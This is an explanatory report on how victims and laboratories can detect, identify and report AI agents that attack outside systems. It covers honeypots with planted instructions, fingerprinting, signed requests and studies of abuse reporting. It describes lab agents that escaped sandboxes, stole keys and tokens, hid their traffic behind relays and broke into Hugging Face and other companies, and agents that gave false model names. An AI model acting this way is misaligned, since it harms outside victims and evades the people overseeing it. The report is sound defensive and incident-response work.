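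Drosera, an open-source honeypot for websites, rates visitors separately for automation, use of a language model and hostility. Fast, regular requests count only as evidence of automation, because a simple script can produce them. To detect language models, Drosera hides a notice in each page that asks automated visitors to register at an address containing a code unique to that visitor. Registering doesn't prove that a language model is reading the page, although Drosera's website claims it does. A person reading the page's source code could follow the instruction, and anyone who knows about the notice could write a script that does.

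Newer models are also much better at recognising planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues hid a request for the agent's identity in a decoy server, and no agent gave its real name in 30 runs with five models. The agents still sent something to the requested address 27 times, including blank messages and invented names, so the request could have revealed that a language model was involved.

But the injected request could also give the decoy away. In all 21 runs that the researchers could use to test this, the agent recognised the request as an injection during the attack, and in 12 it then called the server a trap because of the request. Pasquini and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% of the time without that prompt.

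### Following the traces back

A victim who has recognised an AI agent still has to find out who is running it. The victim usually starts with the source address, the internet address the requests came from. Public registers show which network an address belongs to, and the victim can ask that network's abuse contact about it. If the agent connects straight from a laboratory's own network, the address may be enough. More often it belongs to a cloud host with many customers, and only the host knows which of them was using it.

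A server's internal hostname can be much more specific, like the one that connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records in July. A reused account can connect attacks on several victims, but in the agent cases the account usually belonged to someone whose password or token had leaked.

Relays weaken all of these clues, because the victim sees the relay's address instead of the sender's. OpenAI reports that its agents used the Modal customer's container as a relay in several ways, including forwarding requests through short-lived tunnels and collecting results from public paste sites, where anyone can post text. A victim who traced these requests to the container would have reached the Modal customer, who was also a victim.

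The agents used Hugging Face's own credentials to connect the container to the company's private network, so anyone there who searched the logs for outside addresses could have missed the traffic that came through it. Hugging Face saw many short-lived sandboxes and a control channel that moved between public services. To trace a chain like this, a victim needs each service in turn to check its records, and a tunnel that lasted a few minutes may have left none.

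The lab that runs the agents can also have trouble telling which one acted. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login for its package store, so staff could not tell from the login alone which agent had done what.

Programs differ in the encryption options they offer when opening a secure connection and in the details they attach to web requests. A website can combine these details into a fingerprint. Kang and colleagues, in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), had web agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several open-source projects do the same task on a test website. They recorded how each agent opened its connections, what its requests contained and how it behaved on the page. Fayolle and colleagues, in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), collected connection fingerprints from common browser-automation tools and used decoy websites.

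Lugoloobi and colleagues, in *Known By Their Actions* (2026), focused on identifying the AI model behind an agent. A script on the page recorded what the agent did, and a classifier matched the record to a known model. The researchers also left each agent out of the training data in turn to see whether the classifier would mark it as unknown, which is closer to what a real website faces. They assumed that the website's operator already knew the visitor was an agent.

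At best, such fingerprints identify a product, which may have thousands of users. Many relays also defeat them. When OpenAI's agents sent requests through a screenshot service, the destination website received them from the service's browser.

### Getting an agent to give itself away

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that make agents reveal more. One appears to hold the passwords for a set of electricity substations. To open a session, the agent has to enter the AI model it uses in a field that looks like a normal connection requirement. It must then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change before it gets the passwords. The agent has an incentive to cooperate, and the server contains no suspicious message addressed to an AI.

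The researchers tested three such decoys with 15 models. The agent gave its real name at some point in 89% of the runs, but in 32% it gave a false one, either as well or instead. The most common false names were those of retired models. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model. A victim who found that name in the logs and complained to Anthropic would often have accused the wrong company. The first name given was correct in 76% of the runs, and ignoring placeholders and the names of retired models raised this to 89%.

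When an agent gives no usable name, its writing can help identify the model. On its own, comparing short sequences of letters in the agent's text with samples from each known model picked the right model out of 15 in about half of the runs (45% on one decoy and 54% on another). A random guess would be right 7% of the time. Using names and writing together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of the runs, even when the agents used software or had goals that were missing from the samples.

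Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its commands. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords before the model sees them, so the decoy leaks three differently formatted passwords and records which one comes back, and in what form. It also delays a reply for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether several requests arrive together or one by one. These signs identified the correct harness, out of four, in 92% of runs.

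An agent can also lie about its name when told to. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a particular false name, they did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the combined method fell from 95% to 8%. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a name only if they had writing samples from that model, and otherwise to identify the model from its writing. This brought accuracy back to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker who chose the name of a model they did have samples from would get past the new rule.

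Statistical comparison of an agent's writing with samples from known models is least suited to laboratory accidents. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, so no outsider could have had samples of its writing, and a comparison would have matched it to the closest known model. A laboratory may also use its own harness. The developer hardly needs this method, because if the victim sends it a sentence the agent wrote, it can search its transcripts for that sentence.

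Identifying the model also doesn't identify who is running it. In AISI's test, correctly identifying the model as Mythos 5 would have led Demir to Anthropic, which was not running the agent. Contacting Anthropic would still have been useful if it had passed the message on, since few organisations could have been using Mythos 5 for hacking tests.

### Labels and signed requests

A victim could use an agent identifier to tell whose agent it is without guessing. The identifier is data attached to the agent's requests, showing who operates the agent and where to report problems. It can include a run number that is meaningless to outsiders but lets the operator find the right transcript at once.

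A visitor's label is weak evidence of whose agent it is, because anyone can copy it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers testing stolen passwords on one online marketplace disguised 414,210 visits as AI agent traffic. It also reports that a real AI agent passed for an ordinary desktop browser.

Digital signatures make the label hard to forge. An internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures sets out how to sign web requests, and it can be applied to agents in a few steps:

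1. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls.
2. Its software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the destination and the time.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If somebody copies the signature to a request for another website, or uses it after it has expired, the check fails.

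A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's key sent the request. The operator may not have intended the request, but a victim mainly needs to know whom to call. A missing signature shows nothing, because neither criminals nor most harmless visitors sign their requests.

An agent that has escaped its sandbox can leave off the label if it attaches the label itself, and the agents in Pasquini's test lied about their names when told to. Leaving it off is harder if a gateway at the edge of the tester's network signs everything that leaves, because the agent then needs the key or a way around the gateway. OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from the package store in July, so testers would have to keep the gateway's key well out of reach.

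A gateway would have been most useful for the tests that were accidentally online, because it would have signed their requests even if nobody thought the connection existed. In Anthropic's cases, the agents attacked at least one company through its web application, and a signature in that company's logs would have identified the tester. But a database login is not a web request, so it would have carried no signature.

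WebCache, a central service through which some of OpenAI's research workloads reached the internet, would have been a suitable place to sign requests. In May, agents used it to reach Hugging Face with other people's tokens. If WebCache had signed those requests, anyone checking at Hugging Face could have found out two months before the July break-in that OpenAI's agents were misusing its users' accounts.

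Signing complicates the network because a gateway has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a signature. Websites could also block any request with a tester's label, and AISI wanted its agents to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Testers would have to accept some loss of realism in tests with deliberate internet access.

Relays remain the biggest weakness. AISI's agent sent traffic through Tor and another proxy, and GitHub would not have received a signature from AISI's gateway through either. In July, OpenAI's agents left the company's network through the package store. If the package store's outgoing requests had been signed, the Modal customer whose application the agents took over would have received the label. But the later requests to Hugging Face came from the customer's container, so they would have had no label from OpenAI.

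## Experiments on abuse reports and direct warnings

A victim can complain without knowing whose agent it is facing, by writing to the abuse contact of the network the traffic came from. But the complaint stops the agent only if it reaches someone who can end the run, and most people who receive a security warning from a stranger never reply.

Since 2011, researchers have tested such warnings by notifying the owners of thousands of insecure or hacked systems, leaving others unwarned for comparison, and recording which problems were fixed. None of these experiments involved AI agents, but they provide the best available numbers on how often warnings arrive and how soon anyone acts on them.

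### From a log entry to the right desk

Suppose the parcel company in the invented timeline wants to complain about the break-in. Its logs show the address that the queries came from and the time of each one. The complaint then goes through these steps:

1. The administrator looks up the address in the public database of a regional internet registry, one of the five bodies that hand out internet addresses. The entry names the network that holds the address and usually gives an abuse contact.
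2. The administrator sends that contact the address, the log entries and the exact times, including the time zone. The times matter because a cloud host may give the same address to another customer an hour later.
3. The host's abuse desk works out which customer had the address. It can forward the complaint, suspend the customer or do nothing.
4. If the host forwards the complaint, somebody at the laboratory or its contractor has to connect it with a test and stop the run.

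Code hosts and package registries need fewer steps because they control the accounts on their own service. They usually take complaints through a form. But removing packages and accounts leaves the agent running, as it did in the RubyGems case.

A developer that wants to warn a victim is more likely to start from a domain name. It can look up the domain's registration record (WHOIS data) or try a mailbox that an old internet convention recommends, such as "security@" or "abuse@" followed by the domain. Some websites also publish a file called security.txt in a standard place, with instructions for reporting a vulnerability and the date the information expires.

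Registration records have become less useful since 2018, when many registrars began hiding domain owners' names and email addresses because of European data protection law. The experiments described here all took place before then, so they probably overstate how often a registration record now leads to the domain's owner.

### Contacts at AI developers

A victim that suspects a particular laboratory could write to it instead of the host. OpenAI's help page *How can I report fraud or suspicious activity?* advises people who notice something odd on their own OpenAI account to change their password, log out of all devices and replace any keys that their software uses to reach OpenAI's models. These steps would not stop an agent attacking someone else, and the victim may not have an OpenAI account.

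Laboratories also invite security researchers to report flaws in their products. Staff who handle those reports might recognise a message about a live attack as urgent, but may not know which team is running the agent. It is unclear whether any developer has a contact specifically for people its agents are attacking, or whether anyone would answer it overnight.

In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the AI community lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment and said the company was developing a framework. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was prioritizing its review of past agent activity by the type and severity of harm to outsiders, and described "spam-like activity" as lower-severity. This approach is sensible for working through a backlog but would be risky for sorting incoming complaints.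 A report from DseWiki's moderator in early June would have looked like a spam complaint, yet OpenAI could have learned from it that its agents were posting on the open internet.

Victims may also write to the wrong developer, since agents often give a false model name. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. How they use the agreement is unclear, and a misdirected complaint does not obviously fit any of these categories.

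A developer trying to reach a victim may have an easier time, at least when the victim is a technology company. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face published a security email address for anyone who thought they were affected.

### Warnings that never arrive

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt in early 2016 to report security flaws affecting 35,832 websites. Most of the sites ran old versions of WordPress, a popular program for building websites. The researchers contacted one group through standard mailboxes, a second through registration contacts, a third through the hosting companies' abuse contacts, and a fourth through intermediaries such as CSIRTs. They left a fifth group unwarned. Each message linked to a technical report, and somebody opened the report for only 2,064 sites, or 5.8%.

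That figure probably understates how many people read the message, because someone could read it without following the link. But many messages could not be delivered. Half the WordPress sites in the standard-mailbox group rejected every email, and about a fifth of those in the registration group had no usable address on record.

In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), a follow-up to the 2016 experiment, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues reported on a campaign that covered more than 24,000 domains in early 2017. They emailed the registration contact and four standard mailboxes for each domain. In the first round, emails to "security@" addresses bounced most often, at 85%, compared with 62% for "info@".

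Hosting companies are much easier to reach than website owners. In an experiment on hacked websites for *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (2015), Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues sent one notice to each site's owner and another to its host. Of the 240 notices to owners, 173 bounced, compared with only one of the notices to hosts.

These experiments also serve as rough audits of how many sites and networks have a working contact:

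| Contact | No address found | Bounced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mailboxes of WordPress sites (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | | 50% of sites rejected all messages |
| Standard mailboxes of very popular sites (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | | 28% of sites rejected all messages |
| Registration contacts of WordPress sites (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | 19% | 9% |
| Hosts of WordPress sites (Stock and colleagues, 2016) | 3% | Almost none |
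| Owners of hacked sites (Cetin and colleagues) | | 72% |
| Hosts of hacked sites (Cetin and colleagues) | Almost none | Less than 1% |

Abuse reports sent to a working mailbox may still go unread. In the 2016 experiment, the hosts of about half the sites gave no sign of having received anything. The five largest hosts, which were responsible for 2,082 of the sites, did not open any reports.

Spam filters stop some warnings without telling the sender. In the 2017 campaign, one group of emails contained an image that loaded from the researchers' server, so they could tell when somebody opened the message. Among sites with exposed code repositories, recipients at most mail providers opened 37% or more of the delivered emails, but those at Google opened only 10%. The researchers think Google's filter caught many of the rest. A laboratory that emails a small company could easily run into the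 same filter and wrongly conclude that the company ignored the warning.

### Reading a warning and acting on it

People who opened the 2017 emails often did nothing more. Of the 1,548 sites with an exposed repository, at least 490 had a recipient who opened the email. Someone also opened the technical report for 129 of those 490 sites, and 96 of the 129 fixed the problem. Some people fixed it after reading only the email.

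Owners of outdated WordPress sites were less responsive. Only a third of those who opened both the email and the report fixed the flaw. When the researchers asked 360 owners who had seen a report why they had not acted, 15 replied. Six didn't think a fix was necessary, and some of the others worried about breaking their website or said the content was not their responsibility. The group is very small and self-selected, but the replies suggest that some owners understood the warning and decided to accept the risk.

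Some owners fix problems without being warned, so researchers need a comparison group to tell whether warnings cause fixes. For *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore wrote to people responsible for websites that were spreading malware. Within a day, 32% of the sites covered by a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without a notice.

Stock and colleagues credit Durumeric and colleagues with a larger experiment in 2014, prompted by Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Durumeric's team randomly divided 4,648 abuse contacts into two groups and emailed the groups nine days apart. A day after the first emails, 21% of contacts in the first group had begun fixing their systems, compared with 11% in the second group, which had not yet been emailed. After eight days, the figures were 40% and 27%. The second group caught up after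 receiving its emails.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) warned the operators of three kinds of system: industrial control equipment left open to the internet, firewalls that filtered traffic using older internet addresses (IPv4) but not newer ones (IPv6), and servers that attackers were using to flood other people's networks. The best kind of notice led an extra 11% of contacts to act on the first two problems but had no detectable effect on the third.

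| Experiment | Acted after a notice | Acted without one | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore, malware sites | 32% | 13% | 1 day |
| Vasek and Moore, malware sites | 62% | 45% | 16 days |
| Heartbleed experiment | 21% | 11% | 1 day |
| Cetin and colleagues, hacked sites | 44% to 81% | 26% to 35% | 16 days |
| Li and colleagues, control equipment and firewalls | Up to 18% | About 7% | 2 weeks |
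| Stock and colleagues (2016), WordPress flaws | 26% | 23% | About a month |
| Stock and colleagues (2016), flaws specific to popular sites | 13% | 2% | About a month |
| Stock and colleagues (2018), exposed repositories | 24% | 13% | 6 weeks |
| Stock and colleagues (2018), WordPress flaws | 16.5% | 14% | 6 weeks |

The effects are largest for hacked websites, perhaps because people take an actual intrusion more seriously than a possible one. But the experiments also differ in who received the notices and what counted as acting on them. For example, Li and colleagues counted a contact as having acted if it fixed even one of its machines.

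Warnings have most of their effect early. By the fifth day, operators who had been warned about faulty firewalls were fixing them no faster than operators who had not. In the hacked-website experiment, half the sites that recovered after a notice did so within 1.5 to 4 days, depending on the group, compared with 8 to 14 days for sites that recovered without one.

Contacts who receive an abuse report may act on it without replying. Cetin and colleagues found that 48% of the sites whose contacts never replied were clean after 16 days, a higher share than in either comparison group. Sites whose contacts replied personally did better, with 64% clean within four days, but the experiment had only 11 personal replies.

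### Does it matter what the warning says, or who sends it?

Detail seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. Vasek and Moore found that a minimal notice worked about as well as no notice. For the control equipment and firewalls, detailed emails did better than short ones over the first two days, though the difference could have been due to chance. But when Stock and colleagues sent full details in 2016 to sites they had previously left unwarned, the WordPress sites among them fixed their flaws less often than the sites that had received a short message with a link. The longer emails contained several links, which may have set off spam filters.

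A victim can avoid this by putting the important log entries in plain text. All five operators who asked for more information about the traffic floods wanted logs showing that their machines had taken part. An abuse desk that receives a complaint about an AI agent will probably want the same thing.

The agent's own words may be even more useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes messages in which agents used odd labels such as "OURC817C" for one another. If a complaint included such a label and the host's abuse desk passed it on, the developer could search for it.

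Cetin and colleagues found no significant difference by sender reputation when they sent the same notice from an unknown person's Gmail account, a Dutch university and StopBadware, a well-known organisation that fights malware. But each sender had only about 60 sites in the larger of the experiment's two rounds, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

In a survey after the 2017 campaign, fourteen people complained about an unfamiliar or unproven sender, and one recalled that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Yet sites with exposed repositories fixed them slightly less often after a digitally signed email than after an ordinary one. Most recipients probably don't know what an email signature proves, and a valid signature doesn't make an unknown university any more familiar.

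Translating the messages did not help either. German and Dutch operators were less likely to act on a message in their own language than on one in English, and some suspected fraud because they did not expect an American university to write to them in German. The groups were small, though, with about 70 German and 30 Dutch contacts for each version.

Sending the same warning again has at most a small benefit. Li and colleagues wrote again after a month to contacts who had not acted, and the second message made no difference. In the 2017 campaign, a reminder after two weeks got more exposed repositories fixed, but another reminder two weeks later did not. A victim that gets no answer should probably try a different channel instead of sending a third email.

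In the 2017 campaign, researchers also tried other channels for 364 sites whose owners had not reacted to earlier emails. Among sites with exposed repositories, phone calls got somebody to open the report in five of 20 cases, letters in seven of 30, and another email, sent to an address found by hand on the website, in none of 48. Letters are too slow for a live attack, and 18 of the 67 sent came back. Phone calls are quick, and a quarter is a good result among people who had already ignored several emails.

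Warnings may work better still when the sender already has a relationship with the recipient. *Remedying Web Hijacking*, a study of 760,935 incidents in which attackers took over websites, found that owners were over 50% more likely to clean up when Google could contact them directly. More than 75% of those owners recovered their sites. However, they had signed up for a Google service that monitors websites, so they were probably more attentive than average. Most owners had not signed up, so Google could contact owners directly in fewer than a third of the incidents.

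### How likely is a complaint to arrive in time?

Combining these results gives a rough estimate of the chance that a victim's complaint reaches the people running the agent within a day, assuming the victim does not know whose agent it is and writes to the network that the traffic came from.

The experiment on malware sites shows how likely a notice is to lead to action within a day. Without a notice, 13% of sites were clean after a day and 87% were still infected. With a notice, the clean share was 19 percentage points higher, so the notice changed the outcome for about 22% (19/87) of the sites that would otherwise have stayed infected.

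| Step | Chance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The network has an abuse contact | 97% | Measured in 2016 |
| The complaint leads to action within a day | 22% | Calculated from the malware experiment |
| The traffic came straight from the tester's host, not through a relay | 50% | Guess |
| The host forwards the complaint that day | 50% | Guess |
| The customer's staff connect it with the test that day | 50% | Guess |

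Multiplying these gives:

0.97 × 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.027

The complaint succeeds about once in 37 attempts, or 2.7% of the time. Using the Heartbleed results instead lowers the 22% figure to 11% and the complaint's success rate to about 1.3%.

The answer depends heavily on the three guesses: it would be 11% if each were 80%, and under 0.2% if each were 20%. The steps may also depend on one another, since a host that takes complaints seriously is probably quick to forward them. Even if all three guesses were 100%, only about a fifth of complaints would get through in a day. A busy abuse desk is a serious obstacle even when the victim has the right address and nobody is hiding behind a relay.

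Suppose a developer runs an emergency phone line for people its agents are attacking, and its staff can find and stop the right run within a day in 90% of cases. If the victim calls the right developer half the time, the chance of stopping the run within a day is 45%. The 90% and the half are both guesses, and half is generous, because none of the outsiders who noticed the 2026 incidents first is known to have worked out whose agent was responsible. Even if the victim called the right developer only one time in ten, the chance would be 9%, more than three times the estimate for writing to the host.

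A victim could also contact every large developer, since there are few. Each developer would then have to search its transcripts each time it received such a complaint, which is practical only if the complaint includes something specific to search for.

### Applying the results to AI agents

Most of the experiments concerned a weakness in the recipient's own system, so the results should apply fairly well to a developer that has found an intrusion in its transcripts and wants to warn the victim. They suggest that emailing a small company's "security@" address isn't enough. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, which is consistent with the experiments, but three cases are far too few for a comparison.

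Developers have a large advantage over the researchers because they have fewer sites to contact. The researchers had thousands, so they relied mainly on email. The 2017 team spent about 60 hours on its 364 manual notices, or roughly ten minutes each, including the time to look up contacts. A developer with three victims has time to phone each of them several times.

The developer will still have to persuade the victim that the call is real, because "Our AI broke into your database" sounds like a scam. It could mention a detail that the victim can check in its own logs, such as the time of a login, without asking the victim to click on anything. The developer may also have trouble finding the right person. In the survey after the 2017 campaign, 53% of the websites that answered the question had only one person handling security problems, and 5% had nobody.

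A victim's complaint to the source of an attack is different because it asks the recipient to stop harming someone else. Two of the experiments are close to this case. The hacked websites were spreading malware to visitors or sending them to fraudulent pages, and notices to their owners and hosts clearly helped. Notices to the operators of the servers flooding other people's networks had no detectable effect. Li and colleagues suggest that those operators had received many earlier warnings about the same problem and may have cared little about security.

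A laboratory should be more responsive than either group. It has security staff, it can stop a run without breaking anyone's website, and an attack by its agent could harm it far more than a neglected server harms its owner. The last step of the estimate is therefore more promising than the earlier ones. But OpenAI staff let a test continue in June after an internal alert, so a laboratory may also dismiss a complaint if it believes its test is isolated.

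Complaints about an agent may be harder to verify than complaints about a hacked website. In the second round of the hacked-website experiment, the malicious pages often showed an ordinary error message to anyone who checked them, and recipients cleaned up fewer sites. Cetin and colleagues attribute the drop to this disguise. An AI agent's temporary machine may no longer exist when the abuse desk looks for it. The host would then have only the victim's logs and its own records, and might close the complaint because it sees nothing wrong.

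A hasty response can also hurt the wrong person. In the 2016 experiment, some hosting companies threatened to take customers' websites offline unless the customers fixed the flaws quickly. In the July attack, suspending the Modal customer's application would have cut off one of the agents' relays, but it would also have harmed another victim and would not have alerted OpenAI.

The hardest problem is speed, since even the fastest group in the hacked-website experiment took a median of one and a half days to clean up. An email to an abuse desk cannot prevent a theft as quick as the one at Hugging Face, but it could limit a longer attack. If a complaint with the right details had reached OpenAI's test staff on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, they could have stopped the tests three days before agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

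### AI-written complaints

Cetin and colleagues wrote in 2015 that many companies that handle abuse reports receive thousands of them a day, and that some give priority to senders they trust. AI has since made it much easier to write a long complaint that looks expert. Some of these complaints will describe attacks that never happened, but others will be accurate and useful, because an AI model can help a small company make sense of its logs.

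A modest increase in reports can cause long delays. Suppose an abuse desk can handle 1,000 reports a day and usually receives 900. If AI tools add another 200, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After ten days the backlog is 1,000, and each new report waits a full day before anyone reads it. By then the complaint in the worked estimate has failed at its second step, however good its evidence is.

Extra detail will also become a weaker sign that a complaint is genuine, since a model can invent log entries as easily as it can summarise them. Abuse desks may respond by relying more on senders they know, which would hurt a small victim making its first complaint. They could instead prioritise complaints they can check automatically. For instance, a host can compare a reported time and address with its own connection records and move the complaint up the queue if they match.

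## Coordination through CSIRTs, sharing groups and police: procedures, exercises and proposals

If an abuse desk hasn't read a small company's complaint, the company can ask someone the desk already trusts to complain on its behalf. CSIRTs routinely do this. They also hear from other victims, so they may notice when several describe the same intruder.

Slides from a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish three activities. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction between companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after the event and usually goes one way. Incident response is the real-time effort to contain the damage. A victim can report an incident promptly without helping to stop the attacker. For example, OpenAI's tests went on for another three days after Hugging Face told the police and the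 public about the July break-in.

### How a CSIRT works through a report

Suppose the parcel company in the invented timeline reports its break-in to a national CSIRT on day 4. The staff open a case and ask for any missing details, usually exact times, source addresses and a phone contact. They then prioritise the case, putting attacks that are still going on or that threaten other organisations ahead of those that are over.

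This sorting, called triage, could easily go wrong when an agent is involved. The posts on DseWiki looked like spam, and a CSIRT handling a ransomware case would reasonably have given them the lowest priority.

Next, the staff look for whoever controls the attacking machine. They start with the same public registers as the victim, but also keep lists of named contacts at network operators, cloud hosts and foreign CSIRTs. If the traffic came from a host abroad, they can write to that country's CSIRT, which may know the host's security staff personally. They ask the parcel company what they may pass on, then send the host the relevant log entries with a label that limits further sharing.

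A CSIRT usually closes a case once the victim has removed the intruder and others at risk have been warned, often without learning who was responsible. This is sensible with criminals, because they won't stop when a CSIRT asks them to. A laboratory probably would stop its agent if asked, so in an agent case the source is worth looking for even after the victim is safe.

CSIRTs work mostly by persuasion. They generally can't read a laboratory's transcripts, order it to stop a test or make a cloud host name a customer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can make internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable equipment in critical infrastructure, which helps it warn possible victims but not find attackers. Police can get a host's customer records with a court order, though this takes time, especially across borders.

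### Labels for sharing

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they can share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The last column applies the labels to the name of OpenAI's package server, which Hugging Face found in its records in July.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Effect if Hugging Face had shared the server's name |
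|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals addressed | The recipient at a laboratory couldn't give the name to a colleague who searches the logs |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A laboratory could search its own records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | A testing contractor could also alert the laboratories it works for |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Every member of a sharing group could search |
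| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The intruder could read it too |

AMBER would have suited the July case best, because it would have let every laboratory and testing contractor search for the name without publishing it. But the labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, so a victim has to trust recipients to respect them.

### Whose incident is it?

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about AI security incidents and how the agency shares that information. The playbook's definition of such an incident, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's NIST presentation *AI Incident Management* (2026), covers events that endanger an AI system, another system that the AI system enables or created, or information stored on either.

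The July break-in doesn't fit this definition well, because the AI was the attacker and OpenAI's models had neither created nor enabled Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face could still report it as an ordinary cyberattack, but OpenAI would have had little reason to think the playbook applied to OpenAI.

Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate category for harm caused by an AI system's use or malfunction, and planned separate recommendations for it. They presented on 14 May 2026, three days after OpenAI's agents began uploading packages to RubyGems.

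NIST, NSA and CISA published the recommendations in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies use the US government's new term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" or SI. They define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

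In this scheme, a control incident is one caused by an AI, and a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its data. The July break-in was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, so their reports could have ended up with different teams, or on different forms, with nobody comparing them.

The word "uninstructed" leaves some room for argument. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model had instructions to attack a company with a certain name, and it attacked a real company with that name. A developer reluctant to report could argue that the model did as it was told. The agencies probably meant to cover such cases, since their examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error.

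### Where a victim could take the report

| Body | What it does | Use to a victim of a laboratory's agent |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Takes reports from US organisations, compares them and warns others | Could match a victim's report with a laboratory's, if both send one |
| CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University | Coordinates software flaws between finders and makers; has had an AI security team since 2023 | Suits flaws like those in Artifactory better than live attacks |
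| National CSIRTs in Europe and Asia | Take reports from their own countries and pass them to one another | Could help a victim such as DseWiki's host reach an American company |
| FIRST | Connects response teams and maintains standards | Supplies contacts, but does not handle cases |
| Sector sharing centres (ISACs) | Circulate warnings among companies in one industry | Could warn similar companies |
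| Frontier Model Forum | Lets member developers share threats and vulnerabilities | Only if a member passes on the victim's report |
| FBI | Investigates crimes and notifies victims | Can obtain a host's records through the courts |

Most of these bodies publish little about how fast they act on a report. CERT/CC normally makes a flaw public 45 days after first learning of it, but it can warn the software's maker much sooner.

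The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, to share information about threats among operators of critical infrastructure. That November, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) urged the government to include the AI industry as well. Its inclusion would matter in incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because a centre with only power companies and banks could tell its members that an agent had broken in, but no member could search the agent's transcripts.

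CISA's position is unsettled. The president nominated a new head in November 2026. That month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers wanted closer coordination between the agency and technology companies.

### The advisories followed the company notices

Several public bodies and sharing groups circulated advice about the July break-in. The dates show how far they were behind the companies:

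| Publication | Date | After Hugging Face's notice | After OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OT-ISAC advisory | 24 July | 8 days | 3 days |
| Advisory from Singapore's media and communications regulator | 27 July or later | At least 11 days | At least 6 days |
| ThaiCERT notice | 31 July | 15 days | 10 days |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | By 16 October | About 3 months | Nearly 3 months |

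The earliest, OT-ISAC's *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), went to operators of industrial equipment. OT-ISAC relied on the companies' notices and one commentator's article. It rated the incident informational and told members who used neither Hugging Face nor AI agents that they did not need to act.

OT-ISAC couldn't offer any indicators of compromise because nobody had published any, so it listed suspicious behaviour instead, such as a package store contacting unusual destinations. A company can find an intrusion by looking for such behaviour, but it can't tell from the behaviour whether the intruder is the one that attacked Hugging Face.

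HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes more than 500 files that the agent left in public repositories for later collection. The files had been public all along, but the security company published its analysis after the attack was over, as a companion to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July.

ThaiCERT based its 31 July notice on a news story from the website Dark Reading. ThaiCERT's readers therefore got OpenAI's account third-hand, ten days after OpenAI's first announcement, although the notice also covered the other services OpenAI had disclosed since. The notice may still have been how some Thai administrators first heard of the incident.

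Hugging Face lost time because hosted commercial models refused to analyse the attack. *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* (2026), by Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends choosing and testing a model in advance that can run on the organisation's own machines. It also recommends logging every action an agent takes, so that investigators can reconstruct an attack with thousands of steps.

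All of these notices came after OpenAI and Hugging Face had connected their evidence, so none could have helped them do it. The FBI is the only authority known to have received a report earlier, at least three days before OpenAI's alert. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the FBI asked AI laboratories whether the agent was theirs, and it had no obvious reason to, since Hugging Face's notice had not pointed to any laboratory.

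On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand for organisations that adopt AI agents. The guidance was not meant for organisations attacked by somebody else's agents. Later that month, OpenAI's agents reached RubyGems and DseWiki uninvited.

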